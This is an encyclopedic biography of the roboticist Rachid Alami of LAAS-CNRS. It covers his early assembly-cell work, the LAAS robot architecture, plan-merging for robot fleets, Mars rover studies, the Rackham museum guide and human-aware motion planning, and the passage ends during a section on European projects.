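# Rachid Alami: a career in robotics at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse

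## Who is Rachid Alami, and what posts and honours has he held?

Rachid Alami, born in Morocco in 1954, is a roboticist who has worked since the early 1980s at the Laboratory for Analysis and Architecture of Systems (LAAS) in Toulouse, part of France's national research agency, the CNRS. He works on the software that robots use to decide what to do next, how to do it, and how to coordinate with nearby robots or people. He is known for a method that lets robots in a fleet coordinate their own plans, and for planning methods that take into account the safety and comfort of the people around a robot. He is now an emeritus senior scientist, and in 2019 he took up a chair at ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute.

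LAAS dates from the late 1960s and works on automatic control, computing and microelectronics. According to the University of Glasgow's *LAAS-CNRS*, an undated project page, the laboratory has more than 320 permanent staff, and its robotics and AI department is the largest in France, with 25 staff, 50 doctoral students and seven postdoctoral researchers. When Alami arrived, the initials still stood for a laboratory of automatic control and systems analysis. It was not an obvious choice for a young computer engineer hoping to do AI, and he came to it indirectly.

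### Education and a first job in Morocco

Most of this account of Alami's early years comes from *Oral-History:Rachid Alami*, an interview by Šabanović and Francisco (2011) for the history centre of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. He studied in Morocco until he was 20, following the French system, in which students spend two years preparing for competitive examinations and then choose an engineering school. He had mostly done mathematics and did not want to tie himself to civil engineering or chemistry. He chose computer engineering because it seemed the most general option and the closest to mathematics, and studied it at ENSEEIHT, an engineering school in Toulouse.

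One of his teachers there was Henri Farreny, an AI researcher, whose course ran from electronics and assembly language to artificial intelligence. The course made an impression on Alami only later. He received his engineering diploma in 1978 and went home to work.

Alami first taught at an engineering school in Morocco. Computers were then mainframes, which few schools could afford, so students punched their programs on cards and carried them to a machine elsewhere. He found this frustrating and left for the ministry responsible for dams, which owned the biggest computers in the country. There he built models that used rainfall data to estimate how a flood would develop. He worked with interns from the university in Rabat, read research articles with them, and after almost two years decided to do research himself.

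In 1980 Alami returned to Toulouse and asked Farreny for a doctoral place in AI. Farreny had none to offer, but suggested he ask for Georges Giralt at LAAS, which Alami had never visited. Giralt was starting a large programme and needed someone to write software in a new language, and Alami agreed to do it.

### Georges Giralt and the ARA programme

Giralt (George in the interview transcript) was the central figure of early French robotics. Laumond, in *Robotique*, a summary of his lectures at the Collège de France, traces the idea of an autonomous robot to Shakey, a mobile machine that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s to reason about its own actions. He credits Giralt with taking up the idea in France. Giralt created the robotics and AI group at LAAS, designed the mobile robot Hilare there in 1977, and launched the national programme Automatisation et robotique avancées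 (ARA).

In a later lecture, *Robots et intelligence des machines*, Giralt (1990) described the first industrial robots as blind. If a part was missing, such a robot could still close its gripper and make all the movements of carrying the part across the workshop and setting it down. Giralt wanted machines that people could program at the level of the task. The programmer would ask the robot to pick up a certain object, without giving its position or a distance in centimetres, and the robot would find the object with its sensors and work out the movement.

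Under ARA, researchers and manufacturers worked together to make robots more flexible and easier to program. Alami remembered three themes: advanced manufacturing, autonomous robots, and remote operation of robots, chiefly for nuclear plants. The main centres were Toulouse, Paris, Grenoble and Montpellier, and participants met at workshops two or three times a year. Several of the young people he met there became well-known roboticists, including Vincent Hayward, who was then in Paris. Jean-Claude Latombe, who was a little senior to them and later became a professor at Stanford, ran the Grenoble part.

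Sources differ on the programme's dates. Alami's list of projects, *Rachid Alami*, gives 1980 to 1986. According to *In Memoriam*, Kheddar's obituary of the roboticist Philippe Coiffet, Coiffet coordinated the programme from 1980 to 1984 under Giralt's direction. Both accounts can be correct if the programme continued after Coiffet's term ended in 1984. Blackburn (1984) gives some support for this. *French Plans for Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, his December 1984 report for the US Office of Naval Research, lists advanced robotics among the current CNRS programmes and names Giralt as coordinator of the robotics programme.

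### A Lisp interpreter and the No Name System

Giralt hired Alami to write the robot's reasoning software. AI researchers wrote such programs, planners and rule-based expert systems, in the language Lisp. LAAS had just bought a 32-bit minicomputer, which students could use directly and connect to robots, unlike the mainframes, which they never touched. But each make of computer had its own operating system, and this one came with no Lisp interpreter, the program that reads and runs Lisp code. So Alami's first job was to write one. Because other students in ARA began to use it, he had to maintain it for four years.

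The main result of his doctorate was a system he called NNS, for "No Name System", which he built on top of the interpreter. It programmed and controlled what roboticists then called a flexible assembly cell. The cell had two robot arms with a conveyor belt between them, devices for delivering parts, simple contact sensors, and cameras mounted beside the arms. Both arms were French. One came from SCEMI, a small company, and the other, a big machine, came from Renault Automation, which built robots for the carmaker's own factories. Neither came with control programs fit for research, so colleagues wrote the low-level control while Alami wrote the layer above it. The vision software was primitive and located a part in two dimensions from its outline in black-and-white pictures.

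The test was to assemble part of an electrical contactor, a kind of heavy-duty switch. Parts came in on the conveyor. The system had to identify and locate each part, have an arm grasp it, and either fit it into the assembly or put it aside in a buffer until it was needed. The finished piece went back on the conveyor.

"Flexible" referred to how people programmed the cell. At the time, programmers usually moved the arm through a series of positions, recorded them, and had the robot repeat the recording. Each new product needed a new recording, and a part slightly out of place could spoil the run. With NNS, the programmer wrote a general program that left details open, and the cell used its sensors to fill in such things as the position of a part. One system could therefore serve many different assemblies.

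In the interview, Alami described the robot intelligence of those years as mostly offline, meaning that the reasoning took place before the robot started to move. The work on NNS aimed to go further. In *Programming of flexible assembly cell*, Alami and Chochon (1985) set out to give the running system decision-making abilities as well as to help people write assembly applications. The list of assembly papers on Alami's LAAS-CNRS page describes the contribution as a hierarchical control architecture, or layered software, in which the system could make decisions and refine actions while the cell was working.

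### Task planning and motion planning

The assembly cell is a convenient place to meet two terms that recur throughout Alami's career.

*Task planning* means choosing which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. If a coil arrives on the belt before the housing it belongs in, a person or program has to decide whether to pick it up now, which arm should do so, and where to leave it in the meantime. The result is a list of actions: left arm picks up the coil, left arm puts it in the buffer, right arm takes the housing, and so on. The list contains no geometry, so it doesn't specify how the left arm gets from the belt to the buffer without hitting the right one.

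*Motion planning* deals with that by computing a path that a robot can follow without collision. The standard approach describes the arm by the positions of its joints, q = (q₁, …, qₙ), where n is the number of joints. Each such list is a single point in an n-dimensional space called the configuration space. Some points are forbidden because in that posture the arm would touch the conveyor, the other arm or itself. A motion planner looks for a continuous curve from the starting posture to the final one that avoids all the forbidden points. This lets the planner treat a complicated, jointed arm as a single moving point, but for an arm with several joints the space has many dimensions and the obstacles in it have complicated shapes.

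The two kinds of planning depend on each other. A sensible-looking list of actions may require the left arm to reach a buffer while the right arm is in the way. Then no safe path exists, and the task planner has to change the plan, either by using another buffer or by moving the right arm first. Much of Alami's later research is about this dependence.

In the early 1980s motion planning was new. Alami named Tomás Lozano-Pérez of MIT as an influence on the Toulouse group, which broke an instruction such as "assemble this" into smaller problems and wrote separate planners for them: choosing a grasp, planning the large movement far from the object, and planning the small, careful one close to it. Even planning for a robot on wheels was hard. In *In Memoriam*, their obituary of Jean-Paul Laumond, Chatila, Bicchi and colleagues recall Giralt asking Laumond one morning in late 1985 why Hilare's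 trajectories were so hard to compute. Alami explained that the difficulty came from Hilare's wheels. Like a car, the robot could not move directly in every direction, so it might be unable to follow a path that avoided every obstacle on the map.

Alami kept working on assembly cells until the end of the decade. He and I. Mazon studied how small position errors build up during a manipulation program, and he and P. Freedman studied how to sequence the jobs of a cell that repeats the same cycle. *A failure recovery scheme for assembly workcells* (Lopez-Mellado and Alami, 1990) describes a system in which sensors monitor each task, a set of rules diagnoses any failure, and a two-level recovery module tries to correct it. The problem of recovery hardly arises for a robot that replays recorded movements, because it does not detect failures.

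### Doctorate, CNRS and habilitation

Alami finished his doctorate in robotics at the end of 1983. In March 1984 he presented his system in Atlanta, at what he remembered as the first IEEE robotics and automation conference. He alone wrote the paper, Alami (1984), in *NNS*. Around the same time he toured the main American laboratories, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

Alami's doctorate is probably from the Institut National Polytechnique de Toulouse (INPT), though the sources disagree. His LAAS-CNRS page and his profile on the French open archive HAL, both titled *Rachid Alami*, name INPT, while Šabanović and Francisco name Paul Sabatier University in the introduction to their interview. The two profiles share most of their wording, so they count as one piece of evidence, but they are the closest thing to his own statement of his degrees. Paul Sabatier did award him a later qualification,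 which would explain the mix-up.

In October 1984 Alami joined the CNRS as a junior scientist, expecting to stay for three years, perhaps five. CNRS researchers do research full time and are not professors, and Alami corrected his interviewers when they took him for a professor. Candidates compete nationally for these posts instead of applying to one university. The CNRS recruits an average of only two young researchers a year in robotics (CNRS, 2024).

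Alami received his habilitation from Paul Sabatier University in 1996. In France this is a degree above the doctorate, awarded for a body of research, and it gives the holder the formal right to direct doctoral theses. He later became a *directeur de recherche*, the senior of the two main grades of CNRS researcher.

### Posts

Alami founded the Robotics and InteractionS (RIS) team at LAAS and headed it for ten years. Simon Lacroix was head of the team when he died, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Our colleague Simon Lacroix passes away*. Alami also headed the laboratory's whole robotics department for eight years. His page gives the length of these posts but not their dates. His time as department head almost certainly included 2011, because Šabanović and Francisco introduced him as the current director of robotics and AI research at LAAS when they met him in August of that year.

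Outside the laboratory, Alami co-chaired the interactive robotics group of GDR Robotique for six years. A GDR is a CNRS research network that brings together people from many laboratories. CNRS describes the robotics one as coordinating research themes and watching for new scientific problems. The GDR Robotique programme for 2015–2019 includes a working group on interactions between people and robotic systems, presumably the same group or its successor. It covers robots that share a decision or a task with a person and robots that cooperate with one another, which are also the two halves of Alami's own work.

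For four years he coordinated the ambient intelligence initiative at LAAS. Ambient intelligence means putting sensors and computing into the surroundings so that, for example, a household robot can use cameras in the rooms and its owner's phone. In 2011 he expected robots to operate in such an environment and said his group was only beginning to study it.

### Students and prizes

By August 2026 his page listed 52 doctoral students, 49 of whom had defended their theses, along with 22 postdoctoral researchers and 57 master's students. He told Šabanović and Francisco that each student gets a concrete challenge, but that the group also insists on building complete robots, so several people's work has to fit together and keep working after a thesis ends. His example was a robot that hands an object to a person. He said this sounds like a small problem but can take years, and that whoever solves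 it in a general way has also learned how a robot should approach someone, wait and signal.

Four of the theses Alami advised won prizes. GDR Robotique gave its award for the best French robotics thesis to E. Akin Sisbot for 2009 and Séverin Lemaignan for 2012. Sisbot worked on robot motion that takes people into account, and Lemaignan on how a robot manages knowledge during an interaction. Amit Kumar Pandey came second in the 2013 competition of EURON, the European robotics network. Kathleen Belhassein, whom Alami co-advised with Michèle Guidetti, won the 2022 thesis prize of the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme et de la Société in Toulouse, an institute for the humanities and social sciences.

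These come from the awards page, LAAS-CNRS's *Rachid Alami*, which also has five awards for papers:

| Year | Conference | Award | Subject of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | ISR, Tokyo | Best paper | Planning how to grasp objects of non-convex shape |
| 2008 | MICAI, Mexico | Best student paper | Geometric tools for taking another's visual perspective |
| 2010 | RO-MAN, Viareggio | Best paper | Working out which object a person is referring to |
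| 2016 | HRI, Christchurch | Best paper | A robot that tracks what its partner knows about a shared plan |
| 2022 | ROBOT, Zaragoza | Best paper | Simulated people for research on human-robot interaction |

Alami is a co-author of all five papers. The HRI award, for a paper with Sandra Devin, comes from the conference on human-robot interaction, his main field by then. Four more papers were finalists, one at ICAR in 2011 and three at RO-MAN in 2014, 2021 and 2023. He was an adviser on the 2021 paper, not an author. All the prizes date from 2005 or later, and only the grasping paper does not involve people. None of the prizes is for his work on assembly cells and robot fleets, much of which is older.

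The page also lists a prize for the best comic in a 2008 IEEE contest, although it went to five of his colleagues, including Sisbot.

These are awards for papers, theses and a comic. The page has no heading for personal medals or fellowships of learned societies, so it doesn't show whether Alami holds any. The CNRS also made a short film about him, *Rachid Alami, roboticist* (CNRS Images, 2009), in which he looks back on his career and talks about Jido, a robot at LAAS, and how it interacts with people.

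## What did he contribute to autonomous robots and robot teams?

Alami moved gradually from assembly cells to mobile robots, starting around 1986 or 1987. He told Šabanović and Francisco that assembly had come to look like an engineering job that people solved in advance from computer-aided design models, while researchers interested in autonomy had turned to mobile robots. He did not quite see why, since he thought assembly robots needed autonomy too. He worked on both for a while, and the LAAS-CNRS project list includes FAMOS, a European project on flexible manufacturing, for 1987 to 1989.

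His main partner in the new field was Raja Chatila, who had earned a doctorate on robot navigation in Toulouse in 1981 and joined the CNRS two or three years before Alami. Chatila worked on Hilare, the laboratory's mobile robot, while Alami worked on the assembly cell, and they gradually combined the two lines of research. Chatila later directed LAAS, from 2007 to 2010, and became a professor of robotics, AI and ethics at Sorbonne University in Paris.

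Alami worked on planning and control architecture in this period. LAAS-CNRS lists 15 papers on architecture that he and Chatila wrote together, usually with others, between 1989 and 2001. In the earliest, they and Georges Giralt argued for "task level teleprogramming", which applies Giralt's idea of programming by the task to a robot far from its operator. Chatila and others did some of the group's best-known work from this period, on simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot builds a map while using it to work out where it is. Alami credited this work to his colleagues.

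### A rover for Mars

When the ARA programme ended, Giralt built a new one around autonomous robots. The programme needed an application that required autonomy, and he helped persuade CNES, the French space agency, that a planetary rover was one. Several laboratories then spent years working through a complete Mars mission.

Alami put the signal delay between Mars and Earth at 5 to 20 minutes. If a rover stopped in front of a rock and sent a picture home, the operators' command would arrive 10 to 40 minutes after the picture left, even if they replied at once. A rover moving at 5 centimetres a second covers 60 metres in 20 minutes, so an operator who spots a ditch on the screen may be looking at a place the rover has already reached. Contact was also rare, because the mission relied on a satellite to relay messages at set times, and each contact could carry little data. The operators could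 send roughly one program a day. Between programs, the rover had to cross ground that nobody had mapped in detail, with little power and a small computer.

Alami worked on how to divide the job between the rover and the people on Earth. The team had to decide which computations to run on board, which had to finish within a fixed time, and where to use anytime algorithms, which give a rough answer quickly and improve it while time remains. He also worked with ergonomics specialists on what kind of program an operator should send and through what interface.

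The researchers built vehicles for rough terrain, and CNES made imitation Martian and lunar ground to test them on. In a second phase, industrial firms were to build a fuller prototype, still not capable of spaceflight, under a European technology programme. The flight programme never followed, mainly for lack of money, according to Alami, and the robots never left Earth. CNES was responsible only for the preliminary study, and he thought only Europe as a whole, or a wider group of countries, could have paid for the mission. He said that when American rovers went to Mars, his group understood their parts because it had already thought about the same problems.

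In the interview, Alami placed the rover work between about 1986 and 1992, but he was not sure. LAAS-CNRS lists two projects with CNES, VAP/RISP from 1989 to 1993 and I-ARES from 1993 to 1997. The list is probably more reliable for the project dates, and Alami's earlier dates may include the time Giralt spent preparing the projects.

The group used similar ideas on Earth. In AMR, a European project that LAAS-CNRS dates to 1990–1993, it developed an architecture for remotely directing semi-autonomous robots in hazardous places. Later rescue projects also used robots that had to discover rough ground as they crossed it.

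### The LAAS architecture

A robot of this kind has to make decisions at very different speeds. A planner may take many seconds to find a good order for the day's tasks, but a robot heading for a wall has a fraction of a second to stop. *An Architecture for Autonomy* (Alami, Chatila and colleagues, 1998) described how LAAS divided the software into three levels to handle this. Suppose a robot has to fetch a crate from a storeroom and deliver it to a loading dock by ten o'clock.

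The *functional level*, at the bottom, consists of modules that each handle one job in sensing or movement, such as reading the laser, estimating the robot's position or following a path. Developers specify the modules with a tool called GenoM, which gives every module the same form so that they fit together. A module that follows paths has no information about the crate or the deadline.

Above it, the *execution level* controls the modules and reacts to events as they happen. The team used Kheops, a rule-based system, for this level. A rule might block any request to drive while the robot's arm is sticking out. Because a mistake at this level could cause an accident, the researchers also checked logical and timing properties of the reactive parts.

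The *decision level* is at the top, and its basic unit is a planner paired with a supervisor. The planner, IxTeT, reasons about time as well as actions, so it can work out whether the robot will meet a ten o'clock deadline if it recharges first. The supervisor, PRS, has a library of procedures. It breaks "go to the storeroom" into smaller steps, starts them, and monitors the results. If a door is shut, PRS can try a procedure for another route without waiting for a new plan. Some applications need several such pairs stacked in layers, for example one for the whole mission and another for the current task.

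The LAAS architecture has three levels, while CLARAty, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designed later, has two, one functional and one for decisions. The LAAS design lasted. By 1998 the team had put versions of it on several indoor and outdoor robots, and Ingrand, in *LAAS architecture*, an undated talk summary, describes it as running on all the laboratory's mobile robots. GenoM is still in use. According to LAAS's *Decisional Architectures*, researchers can now produce a formal model of any GenoM component and run the model itself on board a drone to control the drone 10,000 times a second.

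### MARTHA and the trouble with central planning

The architecture was for one robot, but in 1992 Alami took charge of the main LAAS contribution to MARTHA, a European project on fleets of robots that move freight. The project ran until 1996. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes two applications. In the first, a large fleet of vehicles carries big containers around a port or rail terminal. In the second, vehicles carry medium-sized loads between indoor and outdoor areas, as at an airport. Alami remembered thinking about fleets of two to fifty robots.

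If one central computer plans every movement, the space it has to search grows with each vehicle. A vehicle on flat ground has three degrees of freedom: two coordinates for its position and one angle for its heading. A motion planner therefore searches three dimensions for one vehicle and six for two, because whether a position is safe for one depends on where the other is. For fifty vehicles, it has to search 150 dimensions.

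If each of a vehicle's three dimensions is divided into just ten steps, which is far too coarse for real driving, one vehicle has 10³, or 1,000, possible configurations, and the fleet of 50 has (10³)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰. No computer can search that many, and multi-robot planners are still designed to avoid searching the combined space unless nothing else will prevent a conflict.

A central planner also needs up-to-date information from every vehicle, and the data links of the time were slow (Alami gave a figure of 9,600, presumably bits per second). If one vehicle got stuck behind a pallet, the central computer might have to work out the joint plan again.

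### How plan-merging works

Alami, Robert and colleagues (1994), in *A paradigm for plan-merging and its use for multi-robot cooperation*, proposed that each robot should make its own plan and fit it into the plans the others had already agreed. In outline, a robot with a new mission does the following:

1. It plans its route as if it were alone.
2. It obtains the right to merge. Only one robot may merge at a time, though the others keep driving.
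3. It collects the other robots' agreed plans, which include where they are now and what they will do next.
4. It looks for conflicts and adds waiting conditions to its own plan to remove them. It can't rewrite anyone else's plan, but it can ask another robot to send a signal on passing a certain point.
5. If every conflict is gone, the new plan joins the agreed set and the robot carries it out. Otherwise it keeps to its last agreed plan and tries again later.

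For example, three robots, A, B and C, are near a crossing, X. A arrives first, travelling from west to east. No other plan involves X, so A merges its plan unchanged.

Robot B comes from the south and has to deliver a container to a bay north of the crossing. On its own, B's plan would take it straight through X. When B collects A's plan, it finds that both robots will use the crossing, so it adds a condition:

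*A leaves X* before *B enters X*.

A keeps its route and only has to send B a message once it has cleared the crossing. B can start driving immediately, and if the message arrives before B reaches the crossing, B doesn't slow down. If A has broken down, no message comes and B stops at the edge. The method therefore doesn't require predicting exactly when A will pass, which matters when vehicles are often late.

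C then arrives from the west with a container for the same northern bay. It can wait for B to leave the crossing. But B's agreed plan ends in the bay, and B has no next mission yet, so the agreed plans contain no event that frees the bay, and C's merge fails.

C therefore keeps its previously agreed plan, which ends with it parked safely west of the crossing, and asks B to send a message when B has a new plan. Once B has merged a plan to leave the bay and continue north, C tries again. This time C can add a second condition, that B leaves the bay before C enters it, and the merge succeeds. Alami also mentioned that a robot in difficulty could give up temporarily, do something else and come back later.

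Because the robots merge their plans in order, a new plan can wait only for events in plans they have already agreed on, and those older plans never have to wait for the new one. So the agreed plans can't form a circle in which A waits for B, B for C, and C for A.

A merge can fail because two robots are waiting for each other. Suppose B and C meet head-on in a narrow lane. B can't merge a plan until C has one for moving away, and C can't merge until B has one. Both are stopped safely, but they could stay there forever. Alami, Ingrand and Qutub (1998), in *A Scheme for Coordinating Multi-robot Planning Activities and Plans Execution*, listed detecting such deadlocks among the method's properties. The robots can find a deadlock by following the chain of who is waiting for whom until it comes back to the start. Qutub, Alami and Ingrand had written a paper in 1997 on how to resolve one. A natural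 remedy is to let one robot plan for the whole stuck group, which brings back central planning, but for two or three robots instead of fifty.

Robots could also merge plans at more than one level of detail. At a coarse level, B reserves the entire crossing. If that makes traffic too slow, the robots can compare their exact trajectories, and two of them may be able to use different corners of X at once. In *A fleet of autonomous and cooperative mobile robots*, Alami (1996) also discussed robots that plan the next part of a mission while carrying out the current one.

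Alami compared this to a driver joining traffic, who fits in with the cars already on the road and follows the same rules as everyone else. His interviewers suggested it was a sort of democracy among robots, and he half agreed. It seems closer to a queue, since the first robot to merge its plan keeps it and later ones have to adapt. The fleet may lose time this way. If A merges first, B has to wait even if A is carrying nothing urgent and B has a container for a ship about to leave. Gravot and Alami (2001), in *An extension of the plan-merging paradigm for multi-robot coordination*, addressed this by letting users set the robots' priorities and change them while the fleet was running. The method needs good communication and, as Alami said, a certain amount of structure in the environment. A port with marked lanes and crossings suits it well.

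### What the team tested

The first large tests were simulations. In *Ten autonomous mobile robots (and even more) in a route network*, Aguilar, Alami and colleagues (1995) simulated a dozen or more robots, each on its own workstation, and showed the whole fleet in a three-dimensional display. Because the robots ran on separate computers, their programs had to coordinate by exchanging messages, as real vehicles would.

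In *Operating a large fleet of mobile robots using the plan-merging paradigm* (1997), Alami, Fleury and colleagues used three real robots and up to 30 simulated ones. The robots moved loads around a network of routes, and the central computer only assigned tasks. The researchers reported important gains in flexibility and in the fleet's ability to cope with problems. The real robots were Hilare laboratory machines, which are much smaller than container carriers.

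In *Multi-robot cooperation in the MARTHA project* (1998), Alami, Fleury, Herrb, Ingrand and Robert called the project the first to give cooperative abilities to such a large fleet of autonomous mobile robots. The claim may well be right, but the 1997 results support it mainly for simulated fleets. Thirty programs exchanging messages are good evidence that the coordination method works with 30 robots, though weaker evidence that it works on a wet quay, where wheels slip and a vehicle can misjudge its position.

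Others were working on robot teams at the same time, and Alami named Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon, Lynne Parker at MIT and Hajime Asama in Japan.

In MARTHA, a central station assigned the tasks. In the interview Alami described robots that negotiate over who does what, with the nearest one offering to take a job, but that seems to belong mostly to his next project. LAAS lists a 1999 paper by Silvia Botelho and Alami on M+, a scheme in which robots negotiate their tasks among themselves. In *Robots that cooperatively enhance their plans*, Botelho and Alami (2000) had simulated robots in a hospital look for waste in each other's plans. In one demonstration, two robots each plan to open a door, go through and close it again. When they compare plans they find the duplication, so the first robot opens the door and the second closes it.

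### Combining task planning and motion planning

In MARTHA the tasks were mostly journeys, which made it fairly easy to connect the choice of actions with the movements. This is much harder when a robot has to pick things up and put them down. Alami helped to formulate the manipulation planning problem, in which a solution alternates between paths where the robot moves by itself and paths where it carries an object. Each time the robot puts something down, it changes the obstacles for every later movement.

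Suppose a robot has to bring two large crates into a storeroom with one narrow door. A task planner produces a list of actions: carry in the first crate, put it down, go back, carry in the second crate, put it down. The plan is logically valid, but like the action lists for the assembly cell, it contains no geometry. If the robot puts the first crate just inside the door, it can't get the second one through.

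A simple program would first list the actions and then use a motion planner to find the paths. The motion planner would fail only at the second crate, even though the mistake was in where the program put the first. That failure wouldn't show whether the robot needed a different list of actions or just a better spot for the first crate.

aSyMov, a planner that Alami developed with colleagues, searches for the actions and the geometry together. As it builds up the list, it also looks for positions and paths that make each action possible, and it can go back and change an earlier position. In this case it keeps the list and moves the first crate to the back wall. LAAS-CNRS describes aSyMov as the first planner to combine the two effectively in a single, principled framework. That is the laboratory's own assessment, and it depends a good deal on "effectively", because Alami and others had built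 early planners of this type before. He continued with the problem afterwards, working on the side effects of a robot's actions and on how to move heavy objects by pivoting them.

### Robots that fly

Alami's research on robot teams extended to aircraft with COMETS, a European project that ran from 2002 to 2005 and used several different unmanned aircraft for what it called intervention missions. LAAS worked on task allocation and decision-making. Unlike the MARTHA vehicles, the aircraft differed in how much they could decide for themselves. *Embedding heterogeneous levels of decisional autonomy in multi-robot systems* (Gancet and Lacroix, 2004) presented an architecture for such a mixed team, in which each aircraft's abilities and the needs of the task determine where decisions are made. An aircraft with a capable planner can work out its own part of a mission, while a simpler one gets its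 instructions from elsewhere. Lemaire, Alami and Lacroix also published a method in 2004 for a team of aircraft to distribute tasks among themselves, and Alami and Lacroix later studied formation flight with Gautier Hattenberger.

By 2011, Alami said, his work on robot teams had shifted from logistics to rescue and military uses. He was also about to start ARCAS, a European project on flying robots with arms that would work together to assemble structures. He told Šabanović and Francisco that such robots might build or maintain things high on mountains and buildings, or repair an antenna, so that people would not have to climb up. ARCAS ran from December 2011 to December 2015, and LAAS handled both task and motion planning. Alami was returning to assembly almost thirty years after his work on the electrical contactor.

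## How did he turn to robots that work among people?

The MARTHA robots mostly had to deal with each other, and the Mars rover was to be operated from Earth. In the late 1990s Alami, Giralt and their colleagues looked for a new challenge and chose robots that share a room with people. In 1999 Alami and John Canny, a roboticist at Berkeley, organised a workshop at LAAS on what they called human-friendly robotics, which the CNRS and the US National Science Foundation jointly hosted. A second workshop followed in California.

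Alami told Šabanović and Francisco that he believed the Toulouse workshop was the first on robots that work among people. He didn't claim the idea as his own, because he thought people in many places were having it at once. Two robots built elsewhere, Rhino and Minerva, had already guided visitors around museums. The workshop covered the need for engineers to certify that a robot was safe near the public, and the need to make it useful to people who would never program.

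He then won funding for a French project called HR+, short for "Human-Robot Plus". The name meant that a person and a robot together should achieve more than either could alone. LAAS-CNRS dates the project to 2000–2003 and lists among its main results a robot guide at the Cité de l'Espace, a space museum in Toulouse. The guide's first stay there began in March 2004, so either the project ran past 2003 or the museum stays came after it ended.

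### Rackham, the museum guide

The guide was called Rackham. *Rackham* (Clodic, Fleury and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a cylinder 118 centimetres tall and 52 wide, a commercial iRobot model, with a mast on top. The museum designed the head, a helmet that looked like a one-eyed pirate or an African statue, with a working camera for the eye and a decorative nose. The designers made the mast as high as they could to keep the cameras away from children's hands.

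Rackham worked in an exhibition built as the inside of an imaginary spaceship, 25 metres by 10. The room was a bad place for a robot because it was dark and noisy, with cloth walls and narrow passages. The laser scanner missed some transparent obstacles, and the sensors could not detect others that stuck out at head height. The team added these to the robot's map by hand as virtual obstacles. The software was a version of the LAAS architecture, with 16 GenoM modules under a supervisor written in PRS.

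When nobody was using it, Rackham roamed the room until its camera detected a face. It then offered its services through a loudspeaker and an animated head on its touch screen. The visitor chose an exhibit, and Rackham confirmed the choice, displayed its route and set off. If it lost sight of the visitor, it stopped and asked "Where are you?", and if nobody came back it abandoned the mission. To do this, the supervisor had to track the robot's progress, whether the visitor still seemed committed to the tour, and whether the visitor had been given reason to think the robot was committed too.

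Visitors could also speak to Rackham. To find out what people say to a robot, the researchers first had an operator listen by walkie-talkie and send Rackham the matching command. They used hundreds of recordings from these sessions to build a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 150 French words. It reached 84% accuracy despite the noise, and about 60% of visitors used it instead of the touch screen.

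| | All nine stays | 7–20 February 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on missions | 200 hours | 26 hours |
| Missions | about 6,000 | 832 |
| Distance | 66 km | 9.2 km |

About 3,000 visitors used the robot over the nine stays, and the average mission was only 11 metres long. The paper gives the period as March 2004 to November 2006, but the team presented the paper in September 2006, so the end date is probably a mistake.

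In the February fortnight, visitors cut short about 20% of Rackham's missions, and the supervisor called for an operator in about 2%, mostly because of false alarms. The robot never hit a visitor or the furniture, and museum staff could run it without the researchers. Because of the crowds, it averaged only about half a kilometre an hour while moving, roughly a tenth of walking pace.

This is good evidence that Rackham was reliable. The team found the quality of the interaction harder to measure and gave no figures for it, but they noticed that visitors lost interest unless the robot kept in contact with them all the way. It had to show that it was tracking them, and explain why it had stopped or which way it was about to go.

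### Why the shortest path looks wrong

Rackham could explain itself in words, but people often have to interpret a robot by its movement alone. Ordinary motion planners did not account for how a movement looks.

Alami recalled that researchers in motion planning were at first happy to find any path. The paths looked ugly on paper, worse in simulation and awful on a real robot. Researchers then began to optimise them, usually by finding the shortest path in the configuration space, where each point represents one posture of the robot. That path can still baffle someone standing nearby.

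The reason is in how the planner measures length. For an arm with n joints, a common measure of a small move is

√(Δq₁² + … + Δqₙ²),

where Δq is the change in each joint's angle. Ten degrees at the shoulder count the same as ten degrees at the wrist. But if the arm is stretched out to one metre, the shoulder turn moves the hand about 17 centimetres, while the wrist turn moves fingertips 15 centimetres away by less than 3. A path can therefore be short by the planner's measure and still swing the hand widely past someone's face. If the robot is trying to hand over a cup, the person may not realise that this is what the movement is for, or when to reach out.

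Alami concluded that, besides achieving the task, a good plan must be acceptable to people nearby and produce *legible behaviour*, from which a person can tell what the robot is doing and will do next. He summed up his aim as a robot that never seems out of place, because it does the appropriate thing at the right time and place.

### Human-aware motion planning

*Human-aware planning* builds this into the search by scoring plans partly on people's safety, comfort and understanding. E. Akin Sisbot, one of Alami's prize-winning doctoral students, worked on it for wheeled robots. The first version, from 2005, was joint work with Kerstin Dautenhahn's group at the University of Hertfordshire. In *Navigation in the Presence of Humans*, Sisbot, Alami and colleagues argued that a planner should produce paths that are socially acceptable and legible as well as safe. In 2007 Sisbot, Luis Marin-Urias,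 Alami and Thierry Siméon published a fuller account, *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner*.

The planner divides the floor into a grid, gives each cell a penalty and searches for the route with the lowest total. Three components of the penalty depend on the people in the room.

The *distance* cost is highest right beside a person and falls as the robot gets further away. The *visibility* cost is low in front of the person and rises towards the back, where they would have to turn around to see the robot. The *hidden zones* cost applies to places behind furniture or walls, from which the robot could appear suddenly. It is higher close to the person, because a robot appearing at arm's length is more of a shock than one appearing across the room.

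Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A woman is reading in an armchair, and a robot has to cross the room to the kitchen. Each cell on its route costs 1 for the travel, plus whatever the three human costs add. There are three possible routes:

| Route | Travel | Distance | Visibility | Hidden zones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind her chair | 6 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Behind a bookcase, coming out near her | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
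| Across the room in front of her | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

An ordinary planner uses only the travel column and sends the robot behind her chair. The human-aware planner chooses the route in front of her, although it is almost twice as long.

The penalties for disturbing a person are only preferences, though, and a long enough detour can outweigh them. If a sofa lengthened the third route from 11 cells to 17, its total would be 19, and the robot would go behind the bookcase and startle her. The choice of route therefore depends heavily on the weights, which someone has to set. Alami thought they should also vary with the person. A robot might do most of the work for someone who is tired or has trouble moving, but share a heavy load with someone strong.

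### COGNIRON and PHRIENDS

Much of this work took place within COGNIRON, a European project on what its members called the cognitive robot companion. According to CORDIS, they wanted a robot that could serve people in daily life while continuing to acquire knowledge and skills. Alami valued the project because it was basic research with no product to deliver, which gave the partners time to consider the whole problem, including dialogue, learning, movement and user studies.

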